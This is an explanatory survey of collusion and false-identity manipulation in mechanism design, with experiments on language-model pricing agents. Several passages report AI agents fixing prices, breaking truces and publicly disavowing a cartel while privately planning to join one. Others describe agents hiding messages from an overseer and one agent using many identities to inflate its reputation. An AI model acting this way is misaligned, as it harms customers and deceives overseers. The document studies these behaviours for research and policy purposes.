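# Collusion and Multiplied Identities among AI Agents in Markets, Votes and Rankings: What Mechanism Design Can Prevent

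## What counts as coordinated manipulation, and what can the rules change?

Auctions, elections and rating systems combine the reports of many participants into one result, such as a winner and a price, an elected option or a score. Coordinated manipulation is the attempt to influence that result by acting as a group. Separate participants can collude, meaning they act together at the expense of the others, or one participant can pose as a group by opening extra accounts, which computer scientists call Sybil identities. Both practices are much older than artificial intelligence, but they now concern AI researchers because people and firms have begun to let AI agents, programs that pursue a task with little supervision, bid, set prices, vote and leave reviews for them.

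Mechanism design, a branch of economics that began with Leonid Hurwicz in 1960, studies rules that hold up against self-interested participants. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a public introduction to the Nobel prize he shared, gives his definition of a mechanism: participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and what each participant pays.

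Organisers need such rules because participants know things that organisers don't. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) illustrates private values with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where the dinner's worth to one bidder does not depend on its worth to anyone else. An organiser who wants the dinner to go to the bidder who values it most has to rely on what the bidders report, and they may have reason to lie.

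When an AI agent does the reporting, the person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) considers sellers who delegate pricing to agents that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and steer them through the wording of a prompt. Each seller is a principal. Counting participants means counting principals, so ten agents that work for one seller are one participant under ten names. If the ten agents work for ten different sellers, there are ten participants, even if all the agents run on the same model.

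### Misreports, rings and false names

A participant acting alone can manipulate by misreporting. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. One bidder values the item at $100 but bids $70 because she expects that to be enough. A more cautious rival values it at $90, bids $80 and wins. Economists worry less about the lie than about the item going to the bidder who values it less. Raters can misreport in the same way. If three earlier ratings average 6 and a fourth rater believes that 7 is right, an honest 7 raises the average only to 6.25, while a 10 raises it to 7.

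A mechanism is strategy-proof if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bids are secret and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If three bidders value an item at $100, $90 and $40 and bid those amounts, the first wins and pays $90. She can't lower the price by bidding less, because it doesn't depend on her own bid, and bidding below $90 would lose her an item worth $10 more to her than its price. Majority rule between two options is also strategy-proof, because a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option.

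A group of bidders can still gain by colluding. If the bidders at $100 and $90 agree that the $90 bidder will stay away, the price falls to $40 and they have $50 to divide. They have formed a bidding ring, a group that coordinates its bids to pay less. A rule is group-strategy-proof if no group can gain by misreporting together, and Conitzer and Yokoo note that majority rule between two options has this property. Suppose that one voter prefers A and two prefer B, so B wins. B's supporters already have the result they want, and A's supporter can't find a partner who shares her preference. However, the property doesn't cover payments between voters. If A's supporter pays one of B's supporters to switch, both may be better off, and nothing in the voting rule stops them.

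Extra accounts have the opposite effect, letting one person change the result of the vote but giving a bidder no advantage in the auction. In Conitzer and Yokoo's version of the same election, the supporter of A registers two more accounts, votes three times and wins by three to two. In the second-price auction of a single item, an extra bid never lowers the price a bidder pays and may well raise it. A rule can therefore resist a coalition but fail against one person with several accounts, or the reverse.

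Theorists call a mechanism false-name-proof if reporting truthfully under one identity is always at least as good as using several. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) states the condition for auctions as an inequality. The value of what a bidder wins with a single truthful bid, minus her payment, must be at least the value of everything her accounts would win together, minus their total payments. This must hold for every set of false bids she might place and every set of bids from the others. The second-price auction of one item is false-name-proof, but majority rule is not.

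Terminology varies somewhat between papers. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, use a weaker condition, Sybil-proofness, under which a participant who reports truthfully from her own account never gains by adding another. For elections, *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) uses "strongly false-name-proof" only for rules under which a voter gains nothing by casting several ballots, even if the ballots differ. This requirement implies strategy-proofness. Such guarantees are very restrictive. No false-name-proof auction of several goods always achieves the allocation with the highest total value, and in voting the condition excludes nearly every rule that resembles majority rule.

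### Why accomplices are harder to manage than aliases

Pan and colleagues distinguish collusion from Sybil identities in a footnote. Colluders generally want different outcomes, and theorists usually study them within a fixed population. A party that creates Sybil identities can add any number of new participants who share its interests.

Colluders want different things, so every ring has to settle who gets what. When the two bidders split their $50, the one who stays away can ask for a good part of it, since a bid of $90 from her would wipe out the saving. But the winner can promise her a share and then keep it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions under which economists expect collusion to last. It helps if the participants are few, meet repeatedly and can observe one another, if the gains are large,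 and if newcomers find it hard to enter. The group must also be able to detect and punish cheating by its members. Someone who owns ten accounts needs none of this, because she has no partners who could bargain with her or confess to the authorities. She is held back by the cost of each account and the risk that somebody traces them all to her.

The number of voters also matters. In the three-person vote, the supporter of A has at most two people to win over. If B had two hundred supporters, she would need to bribe about half of them or open two hundred more accounts. If accounts are free, opening them would take little more than time.

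Measures against collusion can make the problem of false identities worse. Idowu and colleagues list easier entry as a measure against cartels, because a newcomer outside the cartel can disrupt it. But easier entry also helps operators of false accounts.

The distinction between Sybils and collusion is not perfectly sharp. Pan and colleagues point out that a Sybil can be a real person, such as a friend who participates on someone else's behalf. The friend would pass any check that she is human and has only one account, but she bids with that person's money and for their benefit. If she asks for a share of the gains, the case begins to look like collusion.

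### What a designer can set

A designer decides who may take part and which messages count. In an auction, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the designer also chooses whether bids are open or secret, how many times a participant may bid, and whether the winner pays her own bid or the second-highest. Elections usually involve no payments, but the designer still decides who gets a ballot, what a voter can express on it, whether running totals are public, and how the ballots determine the winner.

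Rules can also control what participants learn about one another. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements. The Commission made the companies stop publishing non-binding price intentions but did not fine them. This left each company less certain of what the others would do.

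Much of what matters happens outside the mechanism. Two bidders can talk before the auction, and one can compensate the other afterwards with a favour in an unrelated deal. Supervising the official channel may not be enough when the bidders are AI agents, since Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents hid messages in ordinary-looking text and an overseer could not detect them. The designer also cannot see who owns an account. In the online settings that Conitzer and Yokoo analyse, the organiser receives identifiers, such as e-mail addresses, and the bids or votes submitted under them. Three votes for A from three people are therefore the same input as three votes for A from one person, and any rule that uses only this input must give the same result for both.

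The designer is left with two kinds of remedy. She can choose a rule under which extra accounts or coordinated bids gain nothing, though such rules usually produce worse outcomes. The extreme case is a coin toss that ignores the votes, which Conitzer and Yokoo remark is false-name-proof because nobody has a reason to vote even once. Or she can add information and enforcement from outside the mechanism, through identity checks, monitoring and penalties.

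### What AI agents change

The theorems hold for any participant that pursues its interests, human or not. AI agents mostly make manipulation cheaper and easier, because a manipulator can start another copy of an agent with a command instead of persuading and paying a human accomplice. Accounts for the copies can be nearly free. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open registries of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets agents register identities and leave feedback on one another. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements showing a median fee of $0.055 for submitting a feedback record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible scenario in which one agent registers many identities and uses them to raise its own reputation score until another firm's vetting agent accepts it as a trustworthy partner.

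An agent can also return under a new name. Idowu and colleagues observe that a developer whose "Model A" has been sanctioned might deploy a "Model A.1" with slightly different parameters and a clean record. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that weighs the future income from its good reputation against a one-time gain from cheating, followed by a restart from a weaker position. If the agent loses little by restarting and can quickly rebuild a credible reputation, it has less reason to avoid cheating. Renaming may also cause problems for a ring, because a member expelled for cheating can return as a stranger. Renaming doesn't protect the cheater if the ring punishes cheating with a price war, because a price war hurts every seller in the market, whatever its name.

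Agents that share a model also tend to act alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and a group of people open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, and paired each with another of its kind. When the rules rewarded matching answers, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two humans. When the rules rewarded different answers, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for humans. The gaps were smaller between different models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls a shared base model the status quo in multi-agent systems, so agents that work for rival firms may well settle on the same choice without communicating.

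Naming a city is very different from fixing a price, though. The copies' difficulty in choosing differently would even hinder some forms of collusion, such as a ring whose members take turns winning, because the members must do different things at the same moment. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also cautions that whether any such figure shows excessive agreement depends on what one expects of independent agents, and on which models and questions one includes. Human subjects are a sensible baseline for the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, but not the only possible one.

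Collusion depends on repeated interaction, which takes less time when sellers change prices faster. In a simulated market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two AI sellers took about 195 rounds on average to reach sustained collusion, and five sellers did not reach it within 1,000. For shopkeepers who change their prices once a week, 195 rounds take almost four years, while agents that reprice every minute complete them in little more than three hours.

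### Where cooperation ends and collusion begins

Coordination is not objectionable in itself. Agents that agree on a meeting time or a file format do what their principals want and harm nobody. Voters who unite behind a compromise candidate are practising ordinary politics, although in mechanism design they count as a group that misreports its preferences. Group-strategy-proofness is a formal property and does not settle whether a joint manoeuvre is wrong. Calling the manoeuvre collusion, however, implies that it is wrong. Idowu and colleagues give the usual definition of collusion as a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms that benefits the participants at the expense of others. To apply this definition, somebody has to specify the norms and decide whose losses count.

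Conduct alone seldom shows whether participants are colluding. In *Coordination, good and bad*, Buterin (2020), one of the founders of Ethereum, argues that the visible actions of colluders often look like those of independent participants, so one has to examine the incentives behind them. Explicit collusion may leave a record of meetings or messages, but tacit collusion, in which sellers watch and respond to one another's moves without any agreement, leaves no evidence beyond the moves themselves.

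AI agents add a case that is harder to classify. Several firms may adopt similar pricing software and arrive at the same high price without reacting to one another, a possibility that *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* also raises. Customers could then pay as much as they would under a cartel. But because the firms have not coordinated, this is not even tacit collusion, and a regulator who wanted to act would need other grounds.

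In practice, what counts as manipulation depends first on the purpose the organiser gives the rules. Pan and colleagues mention concert tickets, which organisers often sell below the price they could get so that devoted fans with small budgets have a chance. If the organiser limits tickets per buyer, a reseller can get round the limit with many accounts. The same reseller could buy the tickets openly at an auction, and few people would call that manipulation.

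An agreement between private parties can be unlawful even if it suits everyone who joins it, and public authorities can overrule it. Idowu and colleagues report that in 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined €329 million for a cartel in which they agreed not to poach each other's employees, exchanged sensitive information and divided up markets.

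Organisers also have their own interests. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* warns that the choice of an institution is likely to reflect what its designer wants. A private seller who runs an auction wants a high price and will regard almost any joint bidding as collusion. A platform that earns a percentage of every sale has less reason to object when the sellers' agents keep prices up.

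## Do AI sellers collude without being told to?

In simulated markets, AI sellers often charge more than the competitive price, even when they are told only to seek profit. The size of this excess varies widely with the model, the wording of the prompt and whether the sellers can exchange messages. Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion, and the disagreement goes back to a theory that economists developed for human sellers decades before language models were used to set prices.

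### Why repeated selling can keep prices high

Suppose several sellers offer the same product at the same cost. If they compete only once, a high price can't last. Each seller could win every buyer by charging a cent less than the rest, so the price falls until it barely covers the cost. If they compete every week, a seller who undercuts the others today has to consider what they will charge next week.

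Call the number of sellers n and the profit that a monopolist would earn in one round Π. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns Π/n per round. A seller who undercuts by a cent takes practically all of Π once. The others then return to competitive prices for good, and everyone earns nothing from that point on. The choice depends on the discount factor δ, which is what a dollar of profit in the next round is worth today. It lies below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the market might close before the next round. A seller who sticks to the high price expects Π/n now, δ times Π/n from the next round, δ² times Π/n from the one after, and so on, which adds up to (Π/n)/(1 − δ). Undercutting doesn't pay if

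(Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers can therefore sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor δ is at least 0.67, and eight sellers can if it is at least 0.875. If the monopoly profit is $120, each of three sellers receives $40 per round. At a discount factor of two thirds, that stream of income is worth $120, the same amount she could take at once by undercutting the others. Each of eight sellers receives only $15 per round, so she must value future income more for the stream to be worth $120.

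Frequent repricing makes the condition easy to meet. A firm that values next year's dollar at 90 cents has a weekly discount factor of about 0.998, which is high enough to meet the condition with nearly 500 sellers. For agents that reprice every few minutes, impatience is hardly an obstacle. But the sellers also have to settle on a price, notice when somebody cuts it, and expect the others to retaliate, and the formula leaves out these harder problems. It also shows only that high prices can last. Charging the competitive price in every round is an equilibrium too, whatever the discount factor, meaning that no seller gains by departing from it alone. Researchers can't tell from theory what price a given AI agent will end up charging, so they have turned to experiments.

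### Sellers that only see each other's prices

The modern debate starts with Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). They let programs set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions, records the rewards and gradually favours those with the highest long-run reward. The programs arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also responded to a price cut by lowering prices for several rounds before returning to the old level, much as the theory of collusion predicts. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, write that many economists doubted this would matter in practice because Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and competitors can easily exploit a firm that relies on it.

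Language models need no training in the market where they will sell, so Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents directly into the market that Calvano's team had used. The two firms' products differ somewhat, so the cheaper seller attracts more buyers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.47; at that price, neither firm can gain in a single round by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. In each round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked or that the competitor was a program.

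The team ran each of two prompts 21 times, with 300 rounds per run. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the profit prompt, they were markedly higher, sometimes above 1.92, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

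A merchant could easily have written either prompt without suspecting that the choice would matter. The remark about lower prices didn't tell the agents anything new, because agents with the profit prompt gave the same answer when the researchers asked them. Another version of the undercutting prompt told agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later. Less patient sellers should find collusion harder to sustain, but the average price over 12 runs was again 1.69. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the prompt gave no discount rate and two sellers of identical goods need a discount factor of only 0.5 to sustain collusion. Even a perfectly rational seller might have kept its prices the same.

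To explain the high prices, Fish and colleagues searched the plans that the agents wrote. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A language model's stated reasons may have little to do with its behaviour, so the researchers tested whether such sentences affected prices. They reset a run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the agent choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

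So text about price wars does change prices, but the effect in a single round, 0.039, is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive price and the monopoly price. The agents' reactions to each other were also much milder than the punishment the formula assumes. With the profit prompt, a rival's cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of about one cent in the next round. With the undercutting prompt, it was associated with a cut of about a fifth of a cent.

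GPT-5.2 also earned profits well above the competitive level, though lower than GPT-4's. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, and profits were a little under halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level.

Collusion is easiest with two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the same kind of market with four sellers, using four models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All four are their makers' cheapest versions, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available. The agents could not communicate, and the prompt mentioned neither competitors' strategies nor coordination. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, from four copies of one model to one copy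 of each, with 20 runs of 200 rounds per combination.

With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per round and each rival's profit falls to 0.08, the same as under competition. With these profits, the sellers can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor is at least a little over one half. The threshold would be 0.75 if their goods were identical. It is lower here because some buyers stay with the more expensive sellers, so a seller gains less by undercutting.

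The table gives Lee's results for the last 50 rounds. The monopoly rent is the extra profit the sellers would earn by moving from competition to a joint monopoly. A run counts as settled if a price changed in at most five of these 50 rounds.

| The four sellers | Share of monopoly rent | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
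| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude sellers typically settled on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds, without communicating, and stayed there. In half of the DeepSeek runs, the sellers undercut each other cent by cent until they were near the competitive price, and in the other half they stopped at a higher price. The GPT sellers' average price was far above what a monopolist would charge. They kept adjusting towards one another's prices, drifted upwards in most runs and lost their buyers. Their low rent therefore reflected lost sales rather than fierce competition, and customers were no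 better off.

### Does it matter that agents think alike?

Copies of one model have an advantage in coordinating without communicating, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Ballestero and colleagues' matching game supports this, since two copies of a model agreed far more often than two people did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples from larger groups of Claude agents. When 30 agents started at the same time to build a game, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their separate copies of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

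Acting alike can also undermine cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all do better if nobody does. The agents could talk and all settled on the same strategy, but then they all betrayed each other at the same moment and ruined their own scores. In another experiment, agents that shared a computer system all kept repeating their requests to get their jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A cartel of copies might fail in the same way, because when one member decides to undercut the others, they have probably just decided to do the same.

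Lee's experiment gives limited support to the idea that competition between AI vendors protects customers by leading rival shops to use different models. Overall, markets with mixed models reached 31% of the monopoly rent and markets with a single model reached 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee reviews, studied pairs of sellers that chose quantities instead of prices, and also found that pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

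The particular mix seems to matter more. Every Gemini seller in Lee's experiment opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both then lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and mostly held them steady after that. Gemini starts and stops at higher prices, so it raises the price in a market it joins. Two Gemini sellers raised the rent in a DeepSeek market from 24% to 73%. Claude starts lower and follows its rivals down in the early rounds, so markets with Claude but without Gemini were less collusive than one would expect from the models in them. Two GPT sellers out of four almost always kept the market from settling.

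These patterns are suggestive at best. None of the seven mixing effects passes Lee's main statistical test after correction for multiple comparisons, and the effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed sign between the two days of data collection. The best-supported result is for the market with one seller of each model. This result passes a second test and was nearly the same on both days. That market reached 2% of the monopoly rent, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. Diversity helped buyers there, but most markets are unlikely to have four sellers that each use a different model.

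In mixed markets, the seller who raises the price may not be the one who profits. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the monopoly rent from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller. When Fish and colleagues paired their two prompts, the agent with the undercutting prompt also charged less and earned more.

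This could in principle bring prices down, since firms might replace an agent that leads prices with one that follows. But Gemini's sellers still collected 59% of the rent in that market, whereas sellers in a market of four DeepSeek agents collected only 24%. A firm whose agent leads may therefore earn less than its rival but more than it would if every agent followed.

### Sellers that can talk

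Sellers that can message each other can agree on a price instead of having to find one. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game, gave them the same wholesale cost and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent had already warned the others that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to divide up the market. The formula implies that eight sellers need more patience than three to sustain collusion, but Anthropic doesn't break its results down by group size.

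When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched prices to the penny through a public board of listings. This may be collusion, as Anthropic says, but sellers with the same costs would also match prices under perfect competition. Their price would be just above cost, while a cartel's would be higher. Anthropic doesn't report the price level, the demand, the number of runs or the model, so this result is much weaker evidence than the agreed price floors.

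Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, has found price-fixing in several generations of models. In its Vending-Bench test, an agent runs a vending machine. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena version. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors.

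The trend did not continue. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other simulations inside the company, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety tests* reports 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The comparison is shaky because, with so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. The individual cases are more informative. In one, NeuronFeed reports, Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

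Many of these cartels don't last. Reece (2026) relays a TechCrunch account of a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. Sol gave up one cent per bottle for a chance at its partners' customers, which is the temptation in the formula. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined several price-coordination schemes and broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Customers of such a cartel might pay too much for a few days and then pay less once a price war starts.

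It's also debatable whether anyone told these agents to collude. Vending-Bench has instructed agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance after a year. No one mentioned price-fixing, but an agent could reasonably read that instruction as permitting a wide range of tactics. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later moved towards similar schemes anyway.

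Buyers can undermine a cartel as well. Most experiments simulate customers with a formula, but *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) also used language models as buyers. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask. The five sellers each had a cost of $80 per lot and the five buyers each valued a lot at $100, so Agrawal and colleagues took $90 as the competitive price. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The sellers could message one another in only ten of the 20 sessions.

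When they could exchange messages, the sellers asked for more, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. But the sellers' total profit was lower, at about $451 versus $613. Dividing profit by the margin per lot suggests roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so the buyers evidently resisted the higher prices. The plausible ranges for profit overlap heavily, at $381 to $521 with messages and $385 to $919 without, so it is safer to conclude that messaging raised prices without visibly benefiting the sellers than that it made them poorer.

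Pressure from management had a larger effect than messages. When the chief executive wrote to sellers that the firm was scoring their average sale price and would decommission those without healthy margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26. Profits again did not rise. The sellers were responding to the way they were scored, so the high prices can hardly be attributed to the agents alone.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that every model tested used a message channel to agree on price floors and enforce them, in auctions of only eight rounds. The agents tried to coordinate even though Agrawal and colleagues had told them which round was the last. In theory, a short game with a known end should discourage this. Everyone should undercut in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Expecting that, everyone should also undercut in the round before,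 and so on back to the first. Human players often try to coordinate in such games too, but the result means that the repeated-game formula is a poor guide to when language models will attempt a cartel.

### Collusion or inertia?

Sceptics accept that the prices are high but question whether collusion explains them. Their case began with Q-learning programs. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) and Abada and Lambin (2023), as Lee summarises them, showed that these programs can end up with seemingly collusive prices because they stop exploring too early to find out that undercutting would be profitable. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on the program's design, in particular whether it also learns from what other prices would have earned. Sceptics therefore see high prices as a fault of crude software that a firm with better software would correct or exploit.

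Fish and colleagues reply that language models arrive ready to use and that their agents do respond to one another. The results with implanted sentences support them, since they show that concern about price wars has some influence on prices. Sceptics can point to Lee's data, in which the price stayed at 3.00, where the agents happened to open, in 4 of the 20 runs with four Gemini sellers. Each seller then earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that alone cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in the next round. No sensible cartel would choose such a price, and fear of punishment could not justify keeping it, because even the punishment would have raised the sellers' profits.

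The sellers in Lee's experiment didn't punish undercutting much either. After round 30, Gemini sellers that were newly undercut by a rival lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. But Lee counted undercuts as small as a cent, which a sensible seller might ignore, so the agents might still retaliate against a deep cut. A better test would force one seller to cut its price sharply and watch how the others respond. Based on the data so far, high prices in these markets seem to persist mainly because the agents stop looking for better ones.

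The agents' own notes are unreliable evidence of collusion, because they described it in markets where there was none. DeepSeek's sellers called the price they settled on tacit collusion even in runs where they had undercut each other down to the competitive price, and Gemini's sellers described the disastrous price of 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

The reason prices are high makes no difference to customers, but it affects what will happen as models improve. If the cause is inertia, agents that search harder should undercut more, and prices should fall. If the cause is a well-founded fear of retaliation, more capable agents may be better at keeping prices high. The experiments so far are consistent with both explanations. GPT-5.2 with long reasoning earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, which favours inertia, while the increase in cartels from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 favours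 fear of retaliation.

### From simulations to real markets

Several features of the experiments probably make collusion look easier than it is. The agents see every rival's price in every round, nobody enters the market, and demand follows a fixed formula. Fish and colleagues still found high prices after adding random fluctuations in demand and differences in quality, but the fluctuations were small. The experiments also use few sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two simulated sellers colluded, but five had not done so after 1,000 rounds. Lee's four Claude sellers colluded within 15 rounds, which shows how much such results depend on the set-up. Anthropic's groups of up to eight agents agreed on price floors, but they could message each other.

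The prompts are another weak point. Real merchants want profit, but they also want to clear their stock, keep regular customers and stay out of court, and they would probably say so in their prompts. Lee used a single prompt for all runs, although Fish and colleagues had already shown that a sentence or two can shift prices by a large part of the gap between competitive and monopoly levels. The results by model therefore show only how four cheap models responded to one prompt in September 2026. A larger GPT model might well not drift as GPT-5 nano did, and Lee expects the ranking of models to change within months.

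Other differences would make collusion worse. Fish and colleagues deliberately let their agents communicate only through prices, while agents in a real marketplace may be able to write to each other. The researchers also point out that some prompts may spread. If many merchants pick the same ready-made pricing assistant from an online store, competing sellers would run the same model with the same instructions, as in most of the experiments.

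Most evidence from actual markets concerns older kinds of pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which compared pairs of stations that competed only with each other. Margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software only helped a station judge its customers better, a single adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that margins rose because the programs responded to each other. Adams and colleagues (2026), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but firms that expect to raise their markups may also be keener to buy such tools.

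Language models have only recently begun to set prices. Fish and colleagues mention Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, but they cite no measurement of the effect on fares. A firm that wants to know whether its agent would collude won't learn much by asking it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, in October 2024, it replied that it would not help them form a cartel because doing so was illegal and unethical. But an earlier version of GPT-4 had already sustained near-monopoly profits in their experiments.

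## Which auction formats help bidders collude?

Bidders who have agreed to collude do best in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, because a member who breaks the agreement gains nothing. In a sealed first-price auction, a member who breaks it can gain a lot. Simple learning programs show the opposite pattern, drifting towards low bids in first-price auctions without any agreement but bidding competitively in second-price auctions.

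### One ring in two formats

In the earlier example, the ring's two bidders value the item at $100 and $90, and an outsider values it at $40. The $100 bidder leads, and her partner agrees to stay away. In a second-price auction, the leader can safely bid her full $100 and pay only $40. If the partner breaks her promise, she has to bid above $100 to win, and she then pays $100 for an item she values at $90. She can raise the leader's price to $90 by bidding $90, but she earns nothing by doing so.

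In a first-price auction, the leader saves money only if she bids low. If the outsider is willing to bid up to $40, she should bid about $41. But her partner, who values the item at $90, can then bid $42, win and earn $48. The leader can prevent this only by bidding about $90, which leaves the ring with no savings.

The leader could pay her partner to stay away. But in the first-price auction she earns only $59 by winning at $41, and a partner who can make $48 by cheating will want at least that much. The leader would keep at most $11, hardly more than the $10 or so she would earn without a ring. In the second-price auction, the partner cannot profit by cheating, so she may accept a much smaller share.

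In *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, Robinson (1985) showed that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays her own bid. In *Bidder Collusion*, Marshall and Marx (2007) extended the analysis to cartels that leave some bidders out and whose members pay one another, like the one in the example.

However, a partner who keeps bidding up to $90 in the second-price auction risks nothing, and she would win if the leader mistakenly bid too little. She therefore never gains by staying away unless the leader rewards her for it. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, point out that the ascending auction also has many equilibria in which the ring breaks down.

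### Open bidding

In an ascending auction, also called an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. That bidder pays roughly the price at which the last rival dropped out, so the ring in the example again pays about $40. Open bidding also lets the ring enforce its agreement, because the leader can see when her partner starts to bid and immediately outbid her.

When several items are on sale, bidders can use their bids to send messages. In American auctions of radio spectrum in the 1990s, some bidders used the last three digits of their bids, which hardly affected the price, to identify themselves or to name a market where they would retaliate. In 1997, the Federal Communications Commission announced a $650,000 fine against Mercury PCS for this kind of signaling. AI agents that can hide messages in ordinary text could presumably hide them in numbers too.

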